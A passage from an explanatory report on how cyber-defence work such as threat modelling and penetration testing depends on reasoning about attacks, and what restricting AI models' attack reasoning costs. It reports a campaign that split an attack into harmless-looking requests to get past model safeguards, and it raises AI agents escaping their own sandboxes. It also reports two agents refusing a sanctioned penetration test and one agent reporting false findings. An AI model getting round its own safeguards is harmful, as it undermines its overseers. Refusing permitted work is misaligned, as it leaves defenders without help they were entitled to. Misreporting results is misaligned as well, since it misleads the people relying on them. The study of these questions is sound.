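# Cyber defence work that requires AI systems to reason about getting past safeguards

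## What does it mean to reason about getting past a safeguard?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from people who have no right to use them. Much of this work involves finding ways a protection could fail. For example, an engineer testing a login page has to consider how a stranger might get past it. Large language models, the AI systems that read and write text and program code, now do much of this work, but their developers restrict it because criminals can use the same reasoning. People in the field disagree about how much these restrictions hinder defenders, and about whether a developer could remove the reasoning that helps attackers without also removing what defenders need.

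### The reset desk

Most large companies protect staff accounts with a password and a second factor, usually a code or a prompt on the employee's phone. Employees lose phones, so companies also run a help desk that can reset the password and move the second factor to a new device. Anyone who persuades the help desk staff to do this can get into the account without the original password or phone.

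FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes a criminal group that works this way. Members first call the help desk to learn what steps it requires for a password reset. They then gather details about one employee from social media, leaked databases and further calls, and call again posing as that employee. In May 2025, after a series of attacks on British retailers, Ellison and Whitehouse, two senior officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended in *Incidents impacting retailers* that companies review how the help desk authenticates staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with wide powers. Companies doing this review need to work out what a caller must know or say to get a reset, as the criminals do, so that they can change requirements an impostor could meet.

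Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 the desk repeatedly reset passwords and second factors for a caller without checking who was on the line. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. Cognizant blames Clorox's own security and says it provided only a narrow help desk service. The case is still open. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported in March that a California judge had dismissed one claim but let most of the suit proceed. If Clorox is right, the desk skipped an identity check it already had, and anyone who compared the recorded calls with the written procedure would have found the fault.

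The Co-op, a British retailer, did check the caller's identity, but the attackers passed. Its chief digital and information officer told Parliament that they posed as a colleague, answered several security questions correctly and got the account reset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*. Comparing the call with the procedure might have turned up nothing, because the weakness shows only when someone asks whether a stranger could learn the answers. Clorox's written procedure may have had the same weakness, since it told the desk to ask for the manager's name and the account username when the company's verification tool was unavailable. Attackers who call help desks scrape similar personal details from LinkedIn, company websites and earlier breaches, according to TechRadar's *'Identity is the new battleground'*.

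### The basic terms

A safeguard is any protection meant to stop an action, whether or not it is software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the field's standard definitions, includes management constraints and personnel security. The questions a help desk asks a caller are therefore safeguards, as is a login page. So are the sandbox (a sealed-off environment) where a company runs an untrusted program and the filter an AI company uses to screen requests to its model.

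A flaw is a weakness that lets someone defeat or avoid a safeguard. NIST's glossary term for this is *vulnerability*, which covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in code. The Co-op's security questions were a flaw in this sense, even if all its computers worked as designed.

Attack reasoning means working out how a safeguard could be defeated or avoided, whatever the purpose. Defence reasoning means working out how to prevent, detect, limit or repair a breach. For a reset desk, defence reasoning leads to a stricter identity check, an email to the employee and the manager after every reset, monitoring for risky logins, and extra care with administrators' accounts.

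The definition of attack reasoning deliberately leaves out motive. A company reviewing its desk does attack reasoning when it asks what a caller could find out, and again when it chooses a repair. Suppose it requires the desk to call employees back on the number it has on file. That stops a caller who has only a name and a good story, but not one who has already persuaded the phone company to move the employee's number to another SIM card, which the FBI and CISA list among this group's methods. Whoever proposes the repair has to consider that second caller to avoid leaving the hole open.

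Attackers also reason about defence. Members of the same group search a victim's email and chat for messages about the intrusion, and they often join the victim's incident calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them.

### Analysis, proof of concept, exploit

Work on a flaw can stop at three points. An imaginary photo viewer with an ordinary bug can illustrate them. Each picture file records the length of its caption. The viewer sets aside room for 100 characters, then copies in the number of characters recorded in the file without checking whether it exceeds 100.

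A security analysis explains what the flaw is, what causes it and where it is, but contains nothing that triggers it. Here it would identify the line that copies the caption, point out the missing comparison, and explain that a long caption will spill into memory that the viewer uses for other things. A programmer can write the repair from that. The analysis may not establish whether the flaw matters, since an earlier part of the viewer might already reject long captions, so that none reaches the faulty line.

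A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure that shows a flaw is real and reachable. In this case, it is a picture with a caption of 500 letter As. If the viewer crashes when it opens the picture, that settles whether the line is reachable. The same file can later be used to test the repair, since the bug is still there if the viewer still crashes.

An exploit turns the flaw into an unauthorised result, such as running code or reading private data. Writing one requires working out what sits next to the caption in memory, and usually getting past further safeguards in the operating system, so that the overflow produces that result instead of just crashing the program. For a defender, the exploit adds evidence of severity, which can help persuade a colleague who thinks a crashing photo viewer can wait until next month. It is also the only one of the three that a stranger could use for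 gain without much more work.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests along a similar line. The paper is a proposal from the AI security company Irregular for deciding which requests a model should decline. Its examples all begin with a scan of a private codebase. A scan for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and a scan for common security flaws contributes a little. Adding "write an exploit" makes the contribution meaningful, and adding an instruction to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them makes it full or nearly so. The scale has no level for the proof of concept, the file that triggers the crash. This gap matters because the crash file is the hardest work to classify as defence or attack, since a defender needs it to confirm the bug and test the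 repair, and an exploit writer would start from it. The top level is more the use of finished work against somebody than a further stage of technical work.

When the safeguard is a procedure, the stages from analysis to exploit are harder to tell apart. A memo stating that a help desk verifies callers by facts anyone can look up is a security analysis. A test call that gets the desk to reset a dummy account is a proof of concept. The same call about a real employee's account, made without permission, is an exploit, though the caller may use exactly the same words.

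### The work that needs it

Attack reasoning comes into four kinds of defence work, in different amounts.

Threat modelling describes what needs protection, who might attack it, by which routes, and which safeguards stand in the way. NIST's entry on *threat modeling* describes it as a way of assessing risk in which the analyst models both the attack and the defence of anything from one piece of data to a whole environment.

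Penetration testing is a trial attack on a system with the owner's permission. NIST describes it as testing in which assessors, working under set constraints, "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", often with the tools that real attackers use.

Vulnerability discovery is the search for unreported flaws, mainly in code. It may end with an analysis or continue to a proof of concept or an exploit.

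Incident response begins after a safeguard has failed. Responders work out what the intruder did and could do next, remove the intruder and restore the systems. The current US guidance (NIST, 2025) aims to reduce the number and impact of incidents.

### Why restrict it, and where

The clearest reason is misuse by people. Linder and colleagues say language models make it easier to do tasks that used to take expertise or long work, including personalising phishing, automating the discovery of flaws and writing exploits. They point to GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. The campaign's operators broke the attack into requests that each looked harmless on their own.

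The other reason concerns the AI itself. An AI agent, a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions, works behind safeguards of its own, such as a sandbox, permission rules and monitoring. These are computer systems and have flaws like any others. A model that can find the way out of a client's sandbox has much of the skill it would need to escape its own. Whether it would try depends on how its training has shaped its behaviour, and a developer may not want to rely on that alone. Some people have gone as far as proposing an AI that never considers ways around its own safeguards.

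These two worries need different remedies. Checking users' identities helps against criminals, but not against a model that misbehaves while working for an honest hospital.

A developer can restrict attack reasoning in five places:

1. In training. The developer keeps attack material out of the training data, or later uses unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or skill.
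2. In refusals. The model keeps the skill but declines the request. Developers usually write a policy first, as Linder and colleagues describe, and then train the model on examples derived from it.
3. In the provider's filter. A separate system, run by the company that hosts the model, blocks a request or passes it to a weaker model.
4. In the user's access. Under a verified access scheme, users who pass a check get a model with fewer cyber restrictions. The check can be anything from basic registration to the full identity checks that banks make.
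5. In the design of its planning. An agent that chooses between possible plans could be one whose designers have arranged that a plan running through a safeguard never enters the comparison, whatever the model knows about how to carry it out.

The filter and the access check work only while a provider runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without either safeguard. Refusals and unlearning are trained into the parameters, but whoever downloads the model can train it further and may undo both.

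### Cost and separability

How much defensive value is lost to a restriction is a different question from whether attack reasoning and defence reasoning can be separated at all. The two kinds of reasoning might be inseparable, yet a particular defender could still lose little if they need little of either from an AI. Or the two might be separable in principle, while every restriction now in use is so blunt that defenders lose a great deal.

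Defensive value is the reduction in expected loss that a measure or tool brings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital expects to lose £100,000 a year to breaches. An unrestricted AI tool would cut that to £60,000 and a restricted one to £75,000. The tools are worth £40,000 and £25,000 to the hospital, so the restriction costs it £15,000. If the hospital can hire a tester for £5,000 to do the work the restricted tool will not do, the cost falls to £5,000. The net cost is lower still if the same restriction also hampers the people attacking the hospital, because that reduces its expected loss.

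The number of refused requests is therefore a poor measure of how much refusals hinder defence work. A refusal may delay a routine chore by a minute or leave a serious flaw unrepaired. Linder and colleagues also note that defensive value builds up in small amounts across very many legitimate users, while a small share of attacks causes most of the harm.

As for separability, people who say that attack and defence can, or cannot, be pulled apart may be making any of four claims.

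| What is separable | What would have to be true | Restrictions that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Some facts help only attackers, and a developer can remove them without removing what defenders need | Filtered training data, unlearning |
| Skill | A model can be good at finding and repairing flaws and bad at exploiting them | Unlearning |
| Outputs | An observer can tell an attack product from a defence product by its content | Refusals, provider filters |
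| Uses | An observer can tell a defender from an attacker even when both want the same product | Verified access |

Any one of these can hold while another fails. The repaired photo viewer and the exploit for it are different outputs, but writing the repair requires understanding how the caption overruns its space, which is a good part of what the exploit writer must understand. The skills may therefore not be as separate as the outputs. A penetration tester's exploit may match a criminal's line for line, and the difference is that the tester has a contract with the owner. A security analysis contains nothing that triggers the flaw, so it counts as a defence product, but until the owner repairs the flaw, the analysis is as useful to a criminal as to the programmer.

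Telling defensive use from offensive use requires evidence of who is asking and why, and the user's own account is weak evidence. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests with different preambles. Both requests asked the model to search cloud storage for credentials and then delete the logs. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

Restricting how an AI plans depends on the AI being able to tell which safeguards the restriction covers. For example, an agent hired to test a client's sandbox but forbidden to think about escaping its own must be able to tell the two sandboxes apart.

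## What does threat modelling lose when some attacks may not be considered?

A threat modeller works out how someone could attack a system and writes it down for whoever decides what to fix. The work is nearly all reasoning about attacks, without carrying any out. If the analyst, or an AI model drafting the document, is not allowed to consider some kind of attack, the company may protect the wrong thing. The omission can remove most of the benefit of the exercise or make no difference, and it is hard to tell which from reading the document.

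### Building a threat model

A threat model of the reset desk would begin with the assets the company wants to protect, which here are the staff accounts, especially the administrators'. The analyst would then draw a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores involved and what passes between them. Some of these flows cross a trust boundary, a point where something arrives from a party the company has no reason to trust yet. A phone call from someone who claims to be an employee crosses such a boundary.

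The analyst next considers who might attack, because a criminal group that can spend a week on research is a different problem from a former employee who already knows the procedure. For each attacker, the analyst lists routes to the asset and the safeguards along them. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Amazon's cloud business that drafts threat models from source code, and it gives every threat the same form: an actor with some access or knowledge takes an action, which has an impact and a consequence. For example, a stranger who knows an employee's name and manager might persuade the reset desk to move the employee's second factor to a new phone, which would give the stranger access to the employee's account and, through it, the payroll.

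The last step is to set priorities, since no company can fix everything. An analyst could list the assets and draw the diagram without thinking much about attackers, but listing the routes an attacker could take requires reasoning about attacks throughout. The priorities depend on that list of routes, so a missing route also distorts how the company decides to spend its money.

### Finding the routes

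Analysts have several methods for making the list less haphazard. One of the oldest is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 in a paper once hosted on Microsoft's website, according to *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. The name is made of the initials of six kinds of harm, and the analyst goes over the diagram imagining each of them in turn. At the reset desk they might look like this:

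- Spoofing: a caller pretends to be an employee.
- Tampering: a caller gets the desk to change the phone number on file.
- Repudiation: someone denies having asked for a reset, and the desk kept no recording.
- Information disclosure: a caller learns which questions the desk asks.
- Denial of service: needless resets lock employees out.
- Elevation of privilege: a caller with an ordinary account obtains an administrator's.

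STRIDE gives the analyst kinds of harm to consider but doesn't set out how an attacker could cause them. Attack trees do. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. In its example, a thief who wants to open a safe could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so they are branches of an OR node. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers during it, so those steps are branches of an AND node. The analyst estimates what each step at the bottom of the tree would cost the thief. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches, so the figure at the top is the cost of the cheapest attack.

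In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Schneier supposes that the owner raises this person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack then rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief hires thugs to threaten the person instead. If the owner leaves the pay alone but the analyst may not consider bribery, the tree also gives $60,000, even though a thief could still open the safe with a $20,000 bribe. Removing an alternative from an OR node can only make the system look safer or leave it looking the same.

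Attack trees also show when people are worrying about the wrong part of a system. Schneier drew one for PGP, an email encryption program whose users were debating whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. He found that key length hardly mattered, because it was far easier to record the victim's keystrokes or alter the program on their hard drive. An analyst who could consider only attacks on the encryption would have recommended longer keys. Schneier guards against gaps by passing the tree to someone else to add to, several times if necessary and perhaps over months, but he accepts that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack.

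ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, relies less on the analyst's imagination because it records what intruders are known to do. The analyst imagines those intruders making their usual moves against a particular system. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain that the catalogue is arranged by tactics, which are an intruder's short-term goals, such as obtaining passwords. Under each tactic are techniques, the means of reaching the goal, and often more specific sub-techniques. They wrote the entries from the intruder's point of view so that defenders would ask what could happen as well as what did. They consider STRIDE too general to show how one action leads to the next, and exploit databases too far removed from the circumstances in which anyone would use the exploits.

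MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has gaps. It draws mainly on public reports, and Strom and colleagues point out that victims never report most incidents publicly. It had no tactic for attacks meant to destroy or disrupt until 2019, when MITRE added one after a rise in ransomware and disk-wiping attacks. MITRE now updates the catalogue twice a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An AI that is not allowed to reason about attacks could still copy entries from ATT&CK, but somebody would have to reason about attacks to judge whether each technique would work on the system in question.

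### The price of a missing route

A standard worst-case formula puts a figure on the loss. Let A be the set of routes open to the attacker and d a set of measures the defender can afford. Then loss(d, a) is the expected loss when the defender has taken measures d and the attacker takes route a, which is the chance that the route works multiplied by the damage. For each set of measures, the attacker picks whichever route gives the highest loss. The defender looks for the measures that make this highest loss as small as possible:

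min over d of max over a in A of loss(d, a)

An analyst who may not consider some routes works with a smaller set, B. This analyst picks the measures that minimise the highest loss within B, but the attacker still chooses from A. Call the unrestricted analyst's choice f and the barred analyst's choice b. The cost of the ban is the difference in true worst-case loss between the two:

cost = max over a in A of loss(b, a) − max over a in A of loss(f, a)

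The loss is never negative, because f is by definition the best choice against the full set. The barred analyst considers only the routes in B, so their forecast is never higher than the unrestricted analyst's. A system therefore tends to look safer on paper when the analyst may consider fewer attacks.

Suppose a breach would cost a company £1,000,000 and an attacker could get in by three routes (all figures here are invented). A stolen password works with probability 0.30, an attack on an unpatched gateway (the machine through which staff connect from outside) with probability 0.10, and a call that gets the help desk to remove the second login factor with probability 0.25. Hardening a route cuts its probability of success to a fifth of its original value, and the company can afford to harden two.

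| Routes hardened | Loss by stolen password | Loss by gateway | Loss by help desk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £300,000 | £100,000 | £250,000 | £300,000 |
| Password and gateway | £60,000 | £20,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Password and help desk | £60,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Gateway and help desk | £300,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 | £300,000 |

The unrestricted analyst hardens the password and the help desk. The worst case falls from £300,000 to £100,000, a benefit of £200,000.

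An analyst who may not consider the help desk never sees its column, so they harden the password and the gateway and report a worst case of £60,000. The attacker then rings the help desk, where the expected loss is still £250,000. The company has saved £50,000 compared with hardening nothing, but it could have saved £200,000, so the ban has cost it £150,000.

If the help desk is more careful, so that a caller succeeds with probability 0.05, the loss by that route is £50,000 even without hardening. The unrestricted analyst then prefers to harden the password and the gateway, as the barred analyst does. Both leave the company with a worst case of £60,000, so the ban costs nothing. If the other figures stay the same, the ban starts to cost money when the caller's probability of success rises above 0.10, the gateway's figure. Below that, the help desk isn't worth one of the two measures. Just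 above it, each further percentage point adds £10,000 to the cost of the ban.

The cost of the ban also depends on how many routes the company can afford to harden. In the careless help desk example, if the company can harden only one route, both analysts choose the password and leave a worst case of £250,000, so the ban again costs nothing. If the company can harden all three, the unrestricted analyst reduces the worst case to £60,000 while the barred analyst still leaves it at £250,000, so the ban costs £190,000. A company that can afford more protection loses more here because it has already closed the routes its barred analyst could consider.

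In each case the loss depends on whether the route the analyst may not consider is the one left open to the attacker. The analyst can't check this, because checking would mean estimating how often a caller gets past the desk. The analyst therefore writes the same document whether the desk is careless or careful, recommending the same two measures and forecasting the same £60,000.

If an AI model says that it will not assess the help desk as a route of attack, a colleague may be able to assess it instead, but if the model leaves the route out without comment, nobody has a reason to check it. An AI barred from thinking about ways past its own safeguards would leave the same gap when it assessed them.

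### How far to trust the figures

The formula assumes an attacker who knows every route and takes the best one. That fits a patient criminal group better than someone who tries whichever route they happen to find. If attackers picked one of the three routes at random, the average loss would be £70,000 with the unrestricted analyst's measures and £110,000 with the barred analyst's, so the ban would cost £40,000 rather than £150,000. Counting only the worst route can also understate the danger. An attacker who tried all three, with independent chances of success, would get in about 20 per cent of the time against the unrestricted analyst's measures and 31 per cent against the barred analyst's, and the ban would cost about £113,000. Under all these versions, the help desk should have had one of the two measures.

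Another simplification is that each measure protects only one route. In practice, a company might limit what any single account can reach, which would reduce the damage from a help desk call even if nobody had considered that kind of attack.

The probabilities are a bigger problem. If the true figure for the help desk were 0.12, the ban would cost £20,000, and if it were 0.40, the ban would cost £300,000. A company that has never tested its desk has little basis for choosing between the two figures. Schneier warns readers not to judge the security of his safe by his own numbers, and expects every value in a real tree to be carefully researched. The values also depend on who is attacking. The costs in one published tree assume an attacker who hires other people for each task, and O'Reilly's *An Alternative* suggests that time estimates might be more useful if the attacker is a skilled intruder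 working alone. Penetration testers can improve on guesses by trying the routes on the live system.

### Threat models written by AI

AI systems leave attack routes out of threat models even when no rule tells them to. Forgetting a route has the same effect as being forbidden to consider it, because the analyst plans without it while the attacker can still use it. Comparing AI-written threat models with expert ones therefore gives some idea of which routes go missing.

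Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, assembled 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, each with a threat model by security engineers. This took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. They gave the designs to six language models and measured recall, the share of the experts' entries that a model also listed. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored highest on all four lists. It found 98.7 per cent of the STRIDE categories and 90.0 per cent of the entries from the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks in web applications, but only 49.9 per cent of the ATT&CK techniques and 39.1 per cent of the entries from CWE, a catalogue of specific kinds of software weakness.

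The model was good at naming the kind of harm but much worse at saying how it would happen. The STRIDE figure overstates its ability, since recall doesn't penalise wrong entries and a model that listed all six categories every time would score 100 per cent. The ATT&CK figure may understate it, because a model can describe the right attack but attach the wrong code. Leo and colleagues found that labelling was the weakest step in their own tool, which used a separate text-matching program to link attack steps to catalogue techniques. Raters accepted only 29 per cent of that program's links, compared with 63 per cent when a language model wrote the whole threat model in one go, labels included.

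Experts also think of threats that the tools miss. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with four human baselines, from both novices and experts, for two biometric identification systems. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but overall performance was low, and it was worst on expert-level threats. The wording of the instructions affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* is slightly more favourable. Three models, tested on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, produced some plausible threats that weren't in the reference list, but their work was shallower and less reliable than the experts'.

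In a much smaller study, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five models to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE categories. For eavesdropping on one of the network's internal links, nearly all the answers listed only information disclosure. The reference answer also included spoofing and tampering, because an attacker who can listen on an unprotected link may go on to impersonate people or alter traffic.

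The models also tended to take the wrong victim's point of view. When an attacker impersonated part of the network, every model called it spoofing, but they often left out the private information that phone users would give the impostor. Six threats is a very small sample, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy say that their reference answers may not be the only correct ones. Still, a model that stops at the first step of an attack will miss the main danger at the reset desk, which is what an impostor does after the reset.

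*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on the same kind of sorting task. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. Threat-modelling specialists make a similar point on the Shostack + Friends Blog about giving a model reference documents and extra tuning, which may improve reliability dramatically but not necessarily enough. Many of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may miss less.

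All these comparisons treat the expert's list of attacks as complete, but it isn't, because experts disagree and forget things too. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided this problem by using two practice applications deliberately built with a total of 70 flaws. They gave the architecture and data flow diagrams to ThreMoLIA, their own tool built on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if some threat in the output described it or the condition that made it exploitable. ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws in its best configuration, and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

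The best configuration combined two runs on the larger application. The team was testing its own tool and did not count false alarms. The applications might have been in GPT-5's training data, so the team renamed them.

Microsoft's tool found every flaw in session management (how a site keeps track of who is logged in) and every flaw in the part of the application that runs in the user's browser, but it missed all ten flaws in the AI customer support assistant. Its library probably has little on attacks against such assistants, so the result resembles what would happen if the tool were banned from considering that whole class of attacks. A company that relied on it could have secured its login sessions thoroughly and left the assistant open to attack.

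Coverage does not measure how much that would cost, because it only counts routes, while the formula weights them. In the worked example, the barred analyst covers two of the three routes whether the omission costs £150,000 or nothing. None of these studies estimated losses or tested how barring a model from a class of attack affected the resulting plan. A ban on AI also costs less if the company's own staff would have listed the help desk anyway, just as the hospital lost less when it could hire a tester.

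For some threat models, adding the attacks an AI left out would be a large job. Leo and colleagues' tool produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each of seven applications. A panel of AI raters scored its threats, attack trees and proposed repairs at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1, with no comparison against an expert working alone. The team says the tool is not meant for penetration testing or other offensive work, and expects specialists to review its output. But every attack step describes something an attacker would do, so a strict rule against attack reasoning would remove most of the document.

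Reviewers may not catch omissions either. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a pilot in which 41 participants judged whether proposed threats were real, some with advice from a language model. Everyone who had the advice accepted the model's first answer, and those groups accepted more false threats than those without it. Most participants had little or no background in security, and the pilot measured threats wrongly accepted, not threats overlooked. But overlooked threats may be harder to catch than false ones, because reviewers have to think of them without seeing them on the page.

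## What does a penetration test show that a checklist does not?

In a penetration test, testers attack the real system and see how far they get, which replaces some of a threat model's guesses with results. Many companies rely instead on a checklist, scanning their machines for known flaws and comparing their settings with a recommended standard. This is cheaper and safer, and it requires little reasoning about attacks. A checklist shows whether each safeguard is present and correctly set, while a penetration test shows whether a particular tester could get past all of them in the time allowed.

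### The four phases of a test

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, before any testing starts, the owner and the testers agree on written rules of engagement, which permit actions that the owner's policies usually forbid. The rules name the systems the testers may attack and those they must not, such as a payroll database that the company can't risk losing. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The rules also set out what happens if the testers find a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in any test this intrusive.

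The testers have to think about safeguards at this stage because they choose which attacker to imitate. An outsider starts with little more than the company's public internet addresses and has to get through the firewall, which filters traffic between the company and the internet. An insider starts behind the firewall with an ordinary account. A company that tests only against an outsider learns little about what a criminal could do with an employee's stolen password.

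During discovery, the testers collect names, addresses and software versions, then compare them with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. They have to infer what they can't see. A machine that doesn't answer may be off or hidden by a firewall. An old version number suggests a flaw, but the owner may have patched the program without changing the number.

The attack phase tests these inferences. If an attempt to exploit a suspected flaw works, the testers have confirmed the flaw, but they often gain only an ordinary account or a view of another part of the network. They then repeat discovery and attack from the new position, working out what else the machine they now control may reach. If an attempt fails, they work out which safeguard stopped them and whether there is a way round it. They also have to predict which actions would do damage, since a test can knock out the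 system it is meant to protect.

Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends with a document that describes and rates the flaws and recommends repairs. The testers have to check each repair for ways round it, as with the help desk's call-back rule.

Scarfone and colleagues include non-technical attacks in penetration testing, such as ringing the help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a password reset. A test like this could provide the success rate that the threat modeller had to guess. Suppose testers make 20 calls about dummy accounts and the desk resets five of them. The estimated success rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 per cent. The interval is wide, but this desk is probably less careful than the one in the earlier example, which an impostor gets past 5 per cent of the time.

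### How three minor findings become a breach

A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks machines against a database of known flaws and gives each match a rating. It rates the flaws one at a time. Suppose it reports three findings at an invented clinic and rates all of them low:

| Finding | Why the rating is low | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The public website shows staff usernames | A username is no use without a password | Names to try |
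| A test copy of the appointments site allows unlimited password guesses | The test copy holds no real patient data | A staff login to a site that can open files on the internal network |
| Any machine on the internal network can read a folder of database backups | Outsiders can't reach the internal network | The patient records |

Each flaw was rated low because of a safeguard that another flaw removes. An outsider takes a username from the website, guesses a weak password on the test site, and uses that site to open the backups. The clinic loses its patient records through three flaws that it would have repaired last if it had followed the scanner's ratings. Tracing these steps also reveals an easy fix, because taking the test site offline would block this attack.

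Scarfone and colleagues warn that low ratings on separate flaws can leave an assessor "falsely confident". Trying every combination of flaws isn't practical, because a list of 40 findings contains 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 ordered chains of three, nearly all of them meaningless. A tester uses attack reasoning to narrow these down, working out what each finding would give an attacker and what the next step requires.

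*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a real attack chain. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several models to attack a staging copy of their research platform, which had the same defences as the live one but no real data. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other users' work by chaining five independent steps. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage.

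Models can also chain a scanner's findings into attack paths. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in which teams from nine British government organisations used AI to examine their public code. One team ran ordinary scanners first, had a model treat the results as leads, and then had further AI agents try to join individual findings into attack paths. Across all the teams, the pilot produced 407 findings, some of them critical and previously unknown, for £13,000 in model usage. The centre doesn't give a separate count for chains, so the total is little help in judging how much the joining step added.

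### What is left without attack reasoning

A penetration test without attack reasoning still produces an inventory of a company's machines, an audit of their settings and a list of known flaws. These are useful, and they rely on attack reasoning that other people did earlier, when they worked out why a setting was dangerous or how a flaw could be exploited. But those people were thinking about systems in general and didn't know how this company's machines were connected.

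The company therefore has no evidence of which findings matter. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a file server that a scanner marks as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted. If the server offers only public files and nobody logs in with a password, the risk may be much lower.

AISI's staff ran into the same problem when they had models review the platform's source code without attacking the running system. This was the easiest method to set up, and it produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had claimed, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate compromises, and safeguards elsewhere already dealt with others. The method took the most human time, because the most experienced engineers had to work out which reports were real.

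### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 computers and other connected devices across 12 subnetworks, and everyone started with a student's level of access. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and a separate step checks each finding before submission. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours and scored the first ten hours.

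The score for each valid finding combined its severity with its technical difficulty, and testers scored higher for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it existed.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
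| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | about $60 |

The $60 is a typical American rate, not what the study paid, which was a flat $2,000 per professional. The version of ARTEMIS that came second overall cost about the same per hour as a person. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half of its findings were false, while the professionals together submitted only two invalid findings out of 71. The scoring favours difficult attacks, but the better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone.

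The agents' mistakes show what they failed to infer. ARTEMIS reported logging in with default passwords because the server returned "OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS looked at the same page, reported some minor settings and moved on. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further in, while ARTEMIS usually submitted what it had found straight away. But ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that no professional broke into, because they gave up when their browsers would not open its outdated page.

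Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and met no refusals, so the refusals depended on how the surrounding software presented the work.

The university already ran monthly vulnerability scans and had strict rules on patching (installing updates that repair known flaws). The professionals still found 49 different valid flaws, and each professional found at least one that gave control of a system. No professional found more than 13, so any one of their tests alone would have missed most of the flaws. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the 49 were already in the university's scan results, so the study can't show exactly how much the testers added to the checklist.

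The conditions were also easier than in a real attack. The IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But ten hours is short for work that usually takes one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at this kind of work.

A 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen used a defended network but did not compare the models with human testers. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, each model had to get from first access to full administrative control without supporting software, and Booz Allen judged its progress from network logs instead of the model's own claims. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen sells cyber services. An updated edition of its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) replaces some of the original rankings after tests of newer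 models.

### Simulated networks

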